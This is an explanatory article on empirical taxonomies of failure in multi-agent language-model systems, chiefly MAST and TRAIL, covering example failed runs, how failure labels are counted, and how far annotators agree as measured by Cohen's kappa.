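# Why multi-agent language-model systems fail: what the empirical taxonomies show

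## Multi-agent systems, execution traces and the measures used to study them

In research on large language models, a multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages under some organising scheme to do one task. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions, message history and, usually, tools such as a Python interpreter or a web browser. Developers divide work this way because a large task breaks into smaller ones, some of which can run in parallel, and each agent needs only the context for its own piece. People have tried multi-agent systems in fields including software engineering, drug discovery and scientific simulation.

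Multi-agent systems have often produced disappointing results. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reported failure rates from 41% to 86.7% on seven open-source systems. Those systems ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are out of date. The researchers also read the logs of runs and sorted the faulty behaviour they found into 14 kinds, which they named the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Others have since applied MAST to newer systems or built rival schemes. How useful such a scheme is depends on whether different readers would give the same log the same labels, and on how often a failure is caused by a single agent.

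A *framework* is the software that defines the agents' roles, the routes their messages take and the rules for stopping. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) separates general-purpose frameworks, which leave those choices to the developer, from task-specific ones, which come with a fixed loop for one family of tasks. AG2 (formerly AutoGen) is a general-purpose kit for programming agents and patterns of conversation between them. ChatDev, which simulates a software company, is task-specific. Failure studies tend to call a system by the name of the framework it ran on. This is harmless for ChatDev but can mislead readers about AG2, because an AG2 result belongs to the particular set of agents the researchers built, such as a pair that solves school mathematics problems.

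A *trace* is the full log of one run, with every message, tool call and result. The traces that Cemri and colleagues used to build their taxonomy averaged over 15,000 lines each. Full traces are not always available. For Manus, a commercial agent platform, the team could check whether the finished programs worked (60% did, on the team's own set of coding tasks), but they could not annotate what had gone wrong in the rest because they did not have full traces.

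### Three arrangements of agents

In an assembly line, each agent finishes its part and hands the product to the next. MetaGPT does this by writing a software company's standard operating procedures into its agents' prompts, so that a coder's output goes to a verifier. The weakness of this design is that an early mistake passes to later agents unless one of them checks for it.

A hierarchy puts some agents in charge of others. In HyperAgent, a system for repairing software, a Planner breaks a bug report into subtasks and passes each one down with two fields, the background and the request. Below it, a Navigator searches the code, an Editor changes it and an Executor runs the tests. Several copies of these agents can run at once if needed. ChatDev has a looser hierarchy. It moves through design, coding and testing in order, but within each subtask one agent leads a conversation and a second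 one assists.

In a star, the specialists communicate only with a central supervisor. Magentic-One, a general-purpose system for web and file tasks, has this shape. HyperAgent is a hierarchy, but it has only one layer of workers under a Planner, so it could also be classed as a star. A hierarchy is clearly different from a star when it has middle managers, which *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) recommends for projects too large for one coordinator.

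Multi-agent systems commonly use central control. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that this design dominated in 2025, though the evidence is a set of published case studies from one framework platform. In other systems, agents coordinate without a centre, through a shared blackboard, votes or auctions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists Kimi Agent Swarm, a newer system, as one where a single orchestrator assigns tasks to a pool of sub-agents and gathers the results. In centralised systems, the orchestrator usually collects what the agents report and decides what to pass on, so the other agents miss any fact that it does not receive or does not relay. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) notes that this makes the orchestrator a potential single point of failure.

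### One failed run

Cemri and colleagues give a short example of such a loss from AppWorld, a benchmark with mock versions of everyday services such as e-mail, a music player and a phone app. They built a star-topology system on top of it, in which each service has its own agent that can read that service's documentation. The supervisor holds the user's personal details, including passwords, e-mail address and contact information. The service agents have instructions to ask the supervisor whenever something is unclear.

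The supervisor sends the phone agent a password and an e-mail address as the username, and tells it to log in. The phone agent prints the phone app's documentation, which describes the username as the account's phone number. It still calls the login function with the e-mail address, and the app returns "Invalid credentials". The phone agent reports back that the credentials are incorrect and asks for the correct ones.

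That message omits the detail the supervisor needed, which is that the username should be a phone number, and the supervisor does not request the format the app requires. The logins keep failing, and the task fails.

Three questions about this log are easy to confuse. The first is whether the run failed. Cemri and colleagues count a run as failed when the system does not achieve the objectives of its task, and a person or an automatic test can often determine this from the result alone. For Manus, this was the only question Cemri and colleagues could answer.

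Finding out what went wrong requires the trace. A *failure mode* is a named kind of faulty behaviour that an annotator marks as present or absent in a trace. The label on the phone-agent run is "information withholding", which MAST defines as a failure to share important information that could have affected other agents' decisions. The failure does not have to be deliberate. An annotator might well add "fail to ask for clarification" because of the supervisor's part in the failure. MAST allows this because it is a *multi-label scheme*, in which one trace can receive several modes. It groups its modes into three *failure categories*, called system design issues, inter-agent misalignment and task verification.

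A run can show a failure mode and still succeed. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 traces of agents diagnosing faults in computer systems. The failure mode "step repetition" appeared in over 90% of the successful runs with the model Kimi-K2. In fault diagnosis, querying the same metric twice is often good practice.

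The failure could be attributed to either agent or to the system's design. The phone agent had the documentation but left out the relevant line. The supervisor supplied the wrong username and never asked about the format. The designers gave the user's details to one agent and the documentation to another, with nothing to ensure that the information would be combined. A better message from either agent would probably have prevented the failure, so an annotator who blames only the phone agent is making a choice. The label "information withholding" describes the behaviour without identifying its cause.

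### Three ways to count the same labels

A trace can carry several labels, so a failure mode's frequency depends on whether it is measured as a share of traces or as a share of labels. In an invented set of ten traces, annotators mark step repetition in traces 1 to 8, "unaware of termination conditions" (the agents carry on after they should have stopped) in 1, 2, 3 and 9, information withholding in 4 and 5, and incorrect verification in 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 and 10. Step repetition therefore appears in 80% of the traces but makes up 40% of the 20 labels.

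| | Labels | Share of all labels | Share of runs showing it | Labels per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 8 | 40% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 4 | 20% | 40% | 0.4 |
| Information withholding | 2 | 10% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Incorrect verification | 6 | 30% | 60% | 0.6 |
| *System design category (the top two modes)* | 12 | 60% | 90% | 1.2 |
| *All modes* | 20 | 100% | 100% | 2.0 |

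Step repetition makes up 40% of the failure labels but occurs in 80% of the runs. For a single mode, the number of labels per run is the same as the share of runs with that mode, written as a decimal. For a category, the two figures differ because one run can contain several modes from it. Here, nine runs in ten have a system design issue, but there are 1.2 such labels per run.

A failure mode's share of all labels can also rise when the mode has not become more common. Suppose a developer fixes incorrect verification completely and changes nothing else. Six labels disappear, and step repetition rises from 40% to 57% of those that remain, although it still occurs in the same eight runs. Shares must sum to 100%, so removing one mode's labels raises the shares of the others. Anyone comparing two systems by these shares can therefore mistake an improvement in one mode for a deterioration in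 another.

Published figures use all three denominators, and it is not always clear which one a figure uses. The best-known MAST chart lists step repetition at 15.7% and describes its figures as prevalence. But the percentages on the chart add up to 100, so they are shares of labels, and 15.7% does not mean that about one run in six showed the behaviour. The share of runs can be much higher than the share of labels. When Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev on the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, step repetition appeared in 96 of 100 runs but made up only 33% of the 293 labels.

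Labels per run measures how many failures occur in the same run. On one set of mathematics problems, the same team found 1.33 inter-agent misalignment labels per run, which can't be read as a percentage of runs because one run can have several labels. Sebin and colleagues divide by failed runs only, and report 2.6 failure modes per failed run for Gemini-3-Flash and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. An average over failed runs will usually be higher than one over all runs, so the two kinds of figure aren't directly comparable.

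### Agreement between annotators

All of these counts depend on correct labels. Researchers rarely have an independent record of what went wrong in a trace, so they instead give the same traces to two annotators and compare their labels. The simplest measure is the share of decisions on which the annotators agree. However, they can often agree by chance, especially when both nearly always answer "absent".

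*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the annotators would agree if each kept their own overall rate of "present" answers but assigned those answers to traces at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the invented example below, two annotators check 100 runs for a rare failure mode and a common one.

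| | Rare mode | Common mode |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark it present | 1 | 46 |
| Only annotator A marks it | 4 | 4 |
| Only annotator B marks it | 4 | 4 |
| Both mark it absent | 91 | 46 |
| Observed agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Chance agreement | 0.905 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 0.84 |

The two annotators disagree on eight of the 100 runs in each column, so raw agreement is 92% in both. For the rare mode, each annotator marks 5 of the 100 runs "present". By chance, they would both mark "present" in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the runs and both mark "absent" in 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, for a total chance agreement of 0.905. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. An annotator who marked every run "absent" would agree with annotator A 95% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

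The same thing happens with real data. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two examiners who examined the eyes of 60 dogs to judge whether they were fit for breeding. For the left eyes, the examiners agreed in 53 cases, or 88%, but nearly all the verdicts were "yes" and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers altered the data to make "yes" and "no" about equally frequent, while keeping the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. They advise reporting agreement separately for each answer, which in the original data was 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no".

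The low kappa seems fair for failure labels, because in the rare column at least one annotator saw the behaviour in nine runs and they agreed on only one of them. Some statisticians still regard such low values as a defect of kappa, since it depends so heavily on the *base rate*, the share of decisions in which the label is truly present. This dependence makes it hard to compare kappas from two studies with different mixes of failures. It also means that the usual verbal grades ("substantial", "almost perfect") rest on somewhat arbitrary cut-offs.

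Rare labels are normal in this field. Information withholding, the failure mode in the phone-agent run, appeared in only 2 of the 400 runs that Cemri and colleagues made with open models. Cohen's kappa also assumes that an annotator picks exactly one category per item, as Moons and Vandervieren (2025) point out in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, and a multi-label scheme breaks that assumption. Researchers usually treat each mode as a separate yes-or-no question instead. They then either average the kappas of the modes, or average the observed and the chance agreement first and compute a single pooled kappa from those. Averaging the kappas fails if neither annotator ever uses a particular mode, because chance agreement for that mode is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. Pooling avoids this problem, but a good pooled kappa can still hide a mode on which the annotators hardly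 agree, so Moons and Vandervieren recommend looking at the kappa of each category as well.

Studies also often use *Fleiss' kappa*, which extends the correction for chance to three or more annotators, and *Jaccard overlap*, which compares the sets of labels that two annotators gave a trace. Jaccard overlap is the number of labels both annotators gave divided by the number that either gave. If they used four different labels between them and shared one, the score is 0.25. Modes that neither annotator marked don't affect the score.

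An *LLM judge* is a language model that labels traces in place of a human. Its prompt typically contains the trace, the definitions of the failure modes and a few labelled examples. Researchers test the judge by computing kappa between its labels and a human's.

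## Reading failed runs by hand: how the MAST taxonomy was built

When Cemri and colleagues started work, there was very little research on how multi-agent systems fail. They chose *grounded theory*, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in 1967. Researchers using this method derive their categories from the data instead of testing an existing hypothesis. It suits a new subject because researchers who start with a checklist of failures tend to find only those failures.

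Cemri and colleagues used *theoretical sampling*, the grounded-theory practice of picking cases that differ in ways that might matter, rather than at random. They picked five frameworks with different purposes, structures and agent roles: MetaGPT, ChatDev, HyperAgent, AG2 and their own star-shaped system on AppWorld. They gave each one the kind of task it was meant for and avoided artificially hard ones. The AG2 agents solved school mathematics problems, HyperAgent repaired bugs in real Python libraries, and ChatDev and MetaGPT wrote small programs such as a two-player chess game. Three of the five systems write or repair software, so the sample varies more in how the agents are organised than in what they work on.

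Six expert annotators then read about 150 traces, each spending more than 20 hours. They used *open coding*: they cut each log into segments and attached a short label, or code, to anything notable, inventing new codes as needed. In one AG2 log, for example, the assistant correctly reports that it can't solve a word problem about ribbon and gift bows because the problem doesn't give the amount of ribbon. The other agent replies "Continue. Please keep solving the problem", the assistant explains again that it needs more information, and the other agent repeats its reply. An annotator might code this as "keeps going when it should stop".

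The annotators also wrote memos about what they saw and used them to compare notes. Each time they created a code, they checked it against the existing ones, a step known as *constant comparison*. For example, if a ChatDev conversation also ran on after the work was finished, they could give it the same code as the ribbon problem. They stopped when new traces showed no new kinds of failure, a point that grounded theorists call *theoretical saturation*. Then they grouped related codes into failure modes, and failure modes into categories.

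Three annotators who separately labelled the same five traces using the first draft of the taxonomy agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.24). They then split, merged, added, deleted and redefined failure modes until they agreed on every mode in those traces. Their agreement was much higher on two new sets of five traces. This process favours distinctions that several people can apply in the same way, so it could have excluded real failure modes that were hard to define.

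### From 15 draft modes to 14

Some of these revisions are still visible in a workflow diagram in the March 2025 version of the paper, which shows an older draft with 15 modes. The final scheme dropped "inefficient sequential execution" and "disruptive backtracking", though part of the latter may survive in "loss of conversation history", which was not in the draft and covers agents reverting to an earlier point in the conversation. The draft's "weak verification" and "no or incorrect verification" became "no or incomplete verification" and "incorrect verification", so partial checks are now grouped with missing ones. Other modes only changed names, such as "task constraint violation", which became "disobey task specification".

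All of this happened before the March paper, which called the scheme MASFT. The team later renamed it MAST. The October 2025 version keeps the same 14 modes and definitions but shortens two category names: "specification and system design failures" became "system design issues", and "task verification and termination" became "task verification". The data changed more, and by October Cemri and colleagues had over 1,600 annotated traces from seven frameworks.

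### The 14 failure modes

| Category | Failure mode | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | Disobey task specification | The system breaks a requirement of the task |
| | Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its role, for example by acting as another agent |
| | Step repetition | Agents needlessly redo a step they have finished |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent messages and goes back to an earlier state |
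| | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognise that they should stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no good reason |
| | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information without asking |
| | Task derailment | Agents drift away from the task |
| | Information withholding | An agent does not pass on something that others need |
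| | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent has told it |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action does not fit its own reasoning |
| Task verification | Premature termination | Work ends before the agents have met the objectives or exchanged what they need |
| | No or incomplete verification | Agents skip some or all of the checking |
| | Incorrect verification | Agents check something but fail to validate it properly |

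Violations of a task specification can be subtle. One user asked ChatDev for a chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4", and got one that accepts pairs of coordinates. ChatDev's chief product officer agent violated its role specification by sometimes setting the product vision and making final decisions that belonged to the chief executive.

Loss of conversation history and conversation reset are easy to mix up. One HyperAgent run shows loss of history. The Executor found that its test code needed lightgbm, a library that wasn't installed, and rewrote the test to use something else. Later it went back to lightgbm as if it had never made the change. In another HyperAgent run, the Planner's analysis of a plotting bug appears twice, word for word, and the annotators marked that run with both conversation reset and step repetition.

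Agents can derail after they have solved the problem. Two AG2 agents had to work out how much a man spent on goats and cows at a market. They got the right answer, $4,500, but then calculated how much money he had left and gave that as their final answer. Agents can also fail to ask for clarification. In AppWorld, the music agent requested an access token, and the supervisor looked through the stored passwords and used one of those instead of asking what kind of token the agent meant.

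The clearest case of ignored input comes from a smaller system in which agents review each other's solutions. One agent calculated that a painter needed 14 more hours to finish a job, and another calculated 49. The first agent agreed in its review that 49 was correct but still answered 14.

Cemri and colleagues also put unproductive conversations under inter-agent misalignment. For example, ChatDev's programmer agent discussed a Wordle-like game with several other agents over seven rounds but never updated its first version of the code. The finished game was playable but had a fixed list of only five words.

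Some of the taxonomy's categories are hard to tell apart. In one HyperAgent run, the Navigator worked out a possible fix for a bug but sent the Planner only snippets of the existing code, and the annotators labeled this information withholding. In another run, the Navigator worked out a fix but sent only the location of the code, and they labeled this reasoning-action mismatch, though either label would fit both runs.

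The verification modes have a similar problem. ChatDev's verifier checked only that a chess program compiled, without running it or comparing it with the rules of chess, so the game accepted badly formed moves. This is incomplete verification by the definition in the table. MetaGPT wrote tests for its own chess program, but they didn't cover the movement rules for pieces other than pawns. The annotators labelled this incorrect verification, although "incomplete" would describe it at least as well.

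### Design faults and model weakness

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models will not remove all of these failures, although they accept that one could blame the failures on the models' limits. They reason that even an organisation of capable people can fail catastrophically if its structure is flawed. They compare the failure modes with research on high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with very few accidents. Such organisations keep a strict hierarchy, which an agent violates when it oversteps its role. They also defer to expertise, which an agent fails to do when it does not ask for clarification.

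The comparison may be a good source of ideas for fixes, but it's weak evidence about causes. The team spells out a match for only two of the eight characteristics that the research lists for these organisations. A model that is bad at following instructions would also overstep its role.

Some of the logs are better evidence that the design was at fault. In the ribbon problem, the assistant reasoned correctly. Its instructions were to put the answer in a box when it had one, but they included no way to report that there was no answer. When the team later rewrote the prompt, they added a rule to return "None" if data was missing. A more capable assistant might have escaped the loop without that rule.

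In other logs, the model itself appears to be at fault. One mathematics problem mentions 20 fish without giving a price, and the assistant added $20 for them. Another involves nine quizzes, with one score missing, and the assistant calculated as if there were ten. A model working alone could make either mistake. The annotators labelled both runs "no or incomplete verification", which is accurate, since no agent caught the error. But a perfect verifier would catch any error, so that label could apply to almost every failure. The team raise this objection and answer that poor specifications, design and communication also contribute to failures.

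The scheme also leans towards design as an explanation for failures. Cemri and colleagues left out common model failures, such as repeated text, because these also occur when a single model answers a single prompt. That makes sense for a taxonomy of multi-agent failures, but it means the taxonomy can't be used to show that model failures matter less. The category name "system design issues" is also a problem, because it states a cause while the modes under it only describe behaviour. If an agent ignores a clear instruction, the run counts as having a system design issue, even though the team concede that disobeying a specification can come from the system's design, the user's prompt or the limits of the model.

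Applying the modes to an agent that works alone can test how far they depend on teamwork. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. "Disobey task specification" and "premature termination" carried over unchanged. Step repetition, loss of history and several others had to be reinterpreted. Withheld information, ignored input and conversation resets, for example, became failures to carry information from one step to the next within the same agent. "Disobey role specification" and the remaining inter-agent modes had to be dropped.

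These reinterpretations are a bit of a stretch, since forgetting a fact is different from failing to tell another agent about it. Still, much of MAST seems to describe weaknesses that a single agent can also have.

The team's trials of fixes are consistent with both design faults and model weakness as causes of failure. With new prompts and a new workflow, ChatDev's success rate on their programming tasks rose from 25% to about 41%, so the design clearly mattered. The remaining failures might need a deeper redesign, as the team argue, or a better model. The logs are good evidence that design faults occur, but they don't establish that these faults matter more than model weakness. Separating the two would take runs that vary the model and the design independently.

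### TRAIL, a scheme built around single steps

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, labelled 148 traces with a quite different scheme. It has 20 labels, plus a catch-all for errors specific to a task's subject. Where MAST's categories came out of the logs, these researchers drew heavily on earlier work about the errors of language models and software tools. They sorted the labels into three areas:

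- Reasoning has eight labels: invented facts, invented tool results or capabilities, poor information retrieval, misread tool output, misunderstanding the problem, choosing the wrong tool, formatting errors and not following instructions.
- System execution also has eight: badly defined tools, faulty set-up of the environment, four kinds of error from outside services (such as a rate limit or a failed login), exhausted memory and timeouts.
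- Planning and coordination has four: losing track of context, calling tools excessively, deviating from the goal and poor task orchestration.

A MAST label applies to a whole trace, so it records that a failure mode occurred but not where. In TRAIL, four annotators went through every model call and tool call in order, noting the step and evidence for each error and whether its impact was low, medium or high. Readers can therefore see which error came first and distinguish minor errors from serious ones. The annotators found 841 errors in 575 of 1,987 logged steps.

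The failed login on AppWorld would be labeled differently under TRAIL. The phone agent's use of an e-mail address as the username, against the documentation, could count as misread tool output at that step. The app's rejection of the login could count as an authentication error, whereas MAST has no mode for a tool or service that returns an error. The phone agent's uninformative message to the supervisor, classified in MAST as information withholding, would fit nowhere in TRAIL except perhaps under task orchestration, which covers both the coordination of subtasks between agents and the monitoring of progress. TRAIL also has no label for a missing or faulty check.

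An error that TRAIL's annotators did record shows the same difference. An agent wrote that it would call the search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the task on the screen. The annotators labelled this a high-impact tool selection error. In MAST it would be a reasoning-action mismatch, which belongs to inter-agent misalignment. A developer who read only the category might look for a fault in the agent's choice of tools under TRAIL, but in its communication with other agents under MAST.

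TRAIL has few labels for coordination partly because it also covers agents that work alone. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) notes that TRAIL's web research traces come from a multi-agent system and its software repair traces from a single agent.

Its error counts also depend on how the researchers set up the runs. To draw out more errors in the software traces, they limited the length of the agent's output and pushed it to explore. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of all errors in the dataset, and some of these may be violations of rules the researchers added to provoke errors.

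### How far a hand-made taxonomy reaches

One clear log is enough to establish that a kind of failure exists, such as an agent using a password as an access token. Reading logs by hand works well for finding such failures because the annotators don't have to anticipate them.

It is harder to know whether the list is complete. Saturation means that more traces of the same sort added nothing new, and Cemri and colleagues don't claim to have covered every failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares MAST with a newer scheme of 65 failure types, based on published research and on problems reported on the code-hosting site GitHub. Of the GitHub failures, 63% belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. These failures arose while people were building, connecting and maintaining their systems, so a study of benchmark runs would mostly miss them.

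The 63% is a rough figure. When the researchers inspected 50 of the failures one by one, they judged that MAST could not express 39 of them. The comparison by type had given 33, and the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50. The new scheme covered all 14 MAST modes, but MAST made finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

MAST also assumes a particular kind of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people or organisations and keep information private. Some of their failures have no equivalent in MAST because they can only happen when agents have separate interests or secrets. The paper also argues that three MAST failures (loss of conversation history, conversation reset and step repetition) result from a shared process and do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. That seems doubtful for step repetition, since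 computer-use agents repeat steps when they work alone.

Hand coding of this kind can't show how common each failure is. Cemri and colleagues chose their systems for variety, so the mix of failures in their traces may not match the mix elsewhere. Most of their published percentages don't come from human labels either. The annotators read about 150 traces to find the failure modes, but in the March study's agreement rounds they applied the taxonomy to only 15 of them, and an LLM judge labelled the rest. *MAD*, the public release of the data, contains 1,642 labelled traces and a separate file of 19 human-labelled traces.

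The reason is probably the time labeling takes. Deshpande and colleagues needed about 110 minutes to label and verify a web-research trace and about 120 for a software trace. At that pace, 1,642 traces would take roughly 3,000 hours.

A taxonomy of this kind also cannot explain the failures it lists. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026), a review of qualitative research methods, classes MAST as work that sorts observations into patterns without adding an interpretive explanation. An annotator can see that the ribbon conversation went on too long and suspect that the instructions were the cause, but someone would have to change them and run the same problem again to find out.

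## How far human annotators agree, and where the categories overlap

The abstract of the March 2025 MAST paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 between human annotators. According to Cemri and colleagues, three experts reached this figure by independently labelling 15 traces in three rounds of five. The kappas for the three rounds were 0.24, 0.92 and 0.84, which average 0.67. The last two average 0.88, so the reported figure leaves out the first round and is based on ten traces.

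Leaving out the first round is reasonable, because it tested a draft that the team then rewrote. But the jump from 0.24 to 0.92 has two possible explanations. The new definitions may have been clearer. The annotators had also just discussed every disagreement on the first five traces, and over the three rounds they spent about ten hours on such discussions, not counting labelling. They probably came to share some understandings that are missing from the written definitions, most of which are one sentence long. Separating the two explanations would require labels from newcomers who had only the written definitions.

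The April 2025 version of the paper adds a test on two systems that the team had not used to build the taxonomy. They tested OpenManus, an open-source system inspired by Manus, on MMLU exam questions, and Magentic-One on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. Cemri and colleagues did not change the definitions and got a kappa of 0.79. This is a fairer test than the earlier rounds because the systems were new, but they don't give the number of traces. It's also not entirely clear who the annotators were, because one passage describes a study of agreement between annotators, while the introduction presents the same figure as a result of applying the team's LLM judge.

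### How precise is 0.88?

With 14 failure modes and ten traces, each annotator made 140 yes-or-no decisions. The accuracy, precision and recall that the team report for their LLM judge imply a base rate of about 16%, so a typical trace has two or three labels. If two annotators each answer "present" 16% of the time, their chance agreement is 0.16² + 0.84², or about 0.73. The kappa formula then gives the share of decisions on which they disagree:

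(1 − 0.88) × (1 − 0.73) ≈ 0.032

That is four or five decisions out of 140. The usual approximation for the standard error of kappa gives

√(0.968 × 0.032 / 140) / 0.27 ≈ 0.055

and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.77 to 0.99. This assumes that the team pooled all the decisions into one kappa for each pair of annotators. Averaging over three pairs makes the estimate slightly more precise.

The calculation also treats the 140 decisions as independent, which they are not. An annotator who misreads a long log is likely to get several of its labels wrong, and some failure modes tend to occur together. If the 140 decisions carried only as much information as 70 independent ones, the lower end of the interval would fall to about 0.73.

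By the same arithmetic, a kappa of 0.92 on five traces means that a pair of annotators disagreed on one or two of 70 decisions, and 0.84 means they disagreed on about three. That difference is too small to show that agreement got worse between the last two rounds. In the first round, a pair would have disagreed on about 14 decisions if the base rate was similar, so the improvement after that round is much too large to be noise.

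Ten traces provide almost no evidence of how well annotators agree on individual failure modes. At a base rate of 16%, they contain about 22 labels. In the April 2025 chart, the five rarest modes (ignored input, role violations, information withholding, conversation resets and loss of history) make up 8% of all labels. If the ten traces had the same mix, those five modes would account for about two labels. The annotators could have disagreed about every case of information withholding and still reached a kappa of 0.88.

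### A larger test with four categories

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide a much larger sample in *Repair or Resample?*. They ran AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One on the same 200 web tasks, such as finding supermarkets near a Chicago park that sell salads for under $15. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed, and three annotators independently labelled every failure. The annotators all had a background in software engineering and first practised on examples with reference labels.

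Three annotators worked independently, using four categories derived from six of MAST's modes, none of which covered verification. They marked every category that applied, chose one as primary, and picked the earliest event in the log where someone could have acted on the error. A fourth annotator then reviewed everything and set the final labels. In the table below, the kappas are Fleiss' kappas for the three independent annotators, and the last two columns describe the final labels.

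| Category | MAST modes behind it | Kappa | Runs with this label | Runs with it as primary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-constraint violation | Disobey task specification | 0.70 | 82% | 23% |
| Repeated or stalled progress | Step repetition, unaware of termination conditions | 0.37 | 54% | 13% |
| Unresolved runtime condition | Fail to ask for clarification, task derailment | 0.72 | 54% | 38% |
| Plan-action-outcome inconsistency | Reasoning-action mismatch | 0.69 | 87% | 26% |

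All three annotators chose exactly the same set of categories in 52% of runs (kappa 0.57). They all picked the same event as the start of the failure in 74% of runs. They agreed on the categories, the primary category and the event in 39% of runs.

Luan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.62 for the primary category, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Pairs of annotators agreed on this category 90% of the time. With agreement that high, kappa could be as low as 0.62 only if annotators gave at least 73% of their primary labels to a single category. But no category exceeds 38% in the final labels, and in 436 of the 536 runs the final labels fully match those of at least one original annotator. Together, these other figures would put kappa at 0.77 or higher, so at least one of the reported figures is probably wrong.

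The kappas for the four separate yes-or-no questions, which also average 0.62, don't have this problem and are closer to what Cemri and colleagues measured. A pair of annotators in the larger study disagreed on about 13% of the yes-or-no decisions, compared with roughly 3% for MAST, so the gap between 0.62 and 0.88 isn't an artifact of how kappa treats rare labels.

Annotators agreed least on repetition, with a score of 0.37. A web agent that loads the same page twice may be stuck, or it may be sensibly retrying after a timeout. The annotation rules count repeated behaviour only after the log has shown that the current plan can't succeed. They exclude a single justified retry and any retry with new parameters or new evidence. Annotators therefore have to judge when the agent had enough evidence to change its plan. According to the paper, low agreement on this category motivated the rule,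 so the annotators may not have had it from the start. If so, agreement with the rule in place could be higher. Sebin and colleagues had a similar difficulty in fault diagnosis, where successful runs contained many repeated steps.

The final labels depend heavily on the fourth annotator, who could overrule the other three even when they were unanimous. This annotator removed 16 task-constraint labels that all three had given and added 123 labels that none of them had given. Of the added labels, 86 were for repeated or stalled progress, making up about 30% of the final labels in that category. Having seen all three sets of notes, the fourth annotator may well have been right, but the kappas don't measure the reliability of this last step, and nobody repeated it independently.

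### Why the two studies differ

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the interval around 0.88 stays above 0.62 even with a generous allowance for dependence. The most obvious difference is that the MAST annotators helped write their definitions. Luan and colleagues trained their annotators with examples and written guidance, which is closer to how an outside team would use a taxonomy.

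The traces differ too. Luan and colleagues kept only failed runs, and their final labels average 2.77 of the four categories per run. The MAST annotators had a long list of modes that were mostly absent, and some of their traces may have come from successful runs. Annotators can easily agree that a clean run has no conversation reset, and kappa corrects for how often each answer occurs but not for how easy the cases are.

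The categories also changed. Merging modes removes some boundaries that annotators could disagree about, which should raise agreement. However, Luan and colleagues also broadened some of the definitions. Their "unresolved runtime condition" originally covered derailment and failing to ask for clarification, but grew to include tool errors, timeouts and pages the agent couldn't open. The 0.72 for that category is therefore weak evidence of agreement on either original mode.

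Asking for a set of labels instead of one is a stricter test, because a single difference makes two sets unequal. Two annotators chose identical sets in 65% of the runs, compared with about 57% expected if disagreements on the four categories had been independent. Disagreements therefore cluster in particular runs, which is a reason to think that the MAST decisions weren't independent either.

The agreement figure of 0.88 still holds for the three well-practised people who labelled ten traces. For someone applying the taxonomy to a new system, roughly 0.6 to 0.8 seems a better guess, with a lower figure for repetition.

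### When one log fits several labels

Some disagreements arise because different failures look the same in the logs. Suppose a planner edits the wrong file after a navigator has found the right one. The navigator may never have reported the file, which is information withholding. The navigator may have reported it and the planner disregarded the message, which is ignored input. Or the framework may have cut the message from the planner's context to save space, which is loss of conversation history. In all three cases, the annotator sees a planner acting without a fact that another agent had.

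Cemri and colleagues discuss this problem and add a fourth possibility, that the message was in the planner's context but the context was very long. Language models sometimes fail to use information in a long context. An annotator would probably label this failure as ignored input, although it comes from a weakness of the model that a single agent would also have.

They argue that this is why the taxonomy needs fine-grained modes. But finer modes only help if the log contains the evidence to choose between them. An annotator can rule out withholding by finding the navigator's message, but to tell ignored input from lost history, the annotator also needs the exact text that the planner's model received at that step. A log that records only the messages between agents doesn't include that text, so two annotators can choose different labels without either making a mistake.

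Other labels overlap because their definitions are related. A conversation reset, for example, usually leads to step repetition. The verification modes can overlap with almost any other. Cemri and colleagues say that MAST should attribute an error the verifier misses to its origin and "not merely" to verification. This leaves open whether the annotator should also mark a verification mode, so two annotators could agree on what happened and still label it differently.

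Luan and colleagues describe a run with a similar ambiguity. Magentic-One had to answer a question about distances and made a claim supposedly based on a route calculation, although the routing tool had returned no result. The first diagnosis of this run differed from the experts'. Under the four categories, the failure could accurately be described as either an unresolved runtime condition, since the system did not address the missing result, or an inconsistency between the claim and the outcome.

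### What the correlations show

Cemri and colleagues measured how strongly their labels correlate across traces to check whether the categories were distinct. A correlation of 1 means two labels always appear together, 0 means neither helps predict the other, and a negative value means they appear together less often than expected by chance.

| | March 2025 version | April 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
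| Between the three categories | 0.43 to 0.52 | 0.17 to 0.32 |
| Highest between two failure modes | 0.95 | 0.63 |

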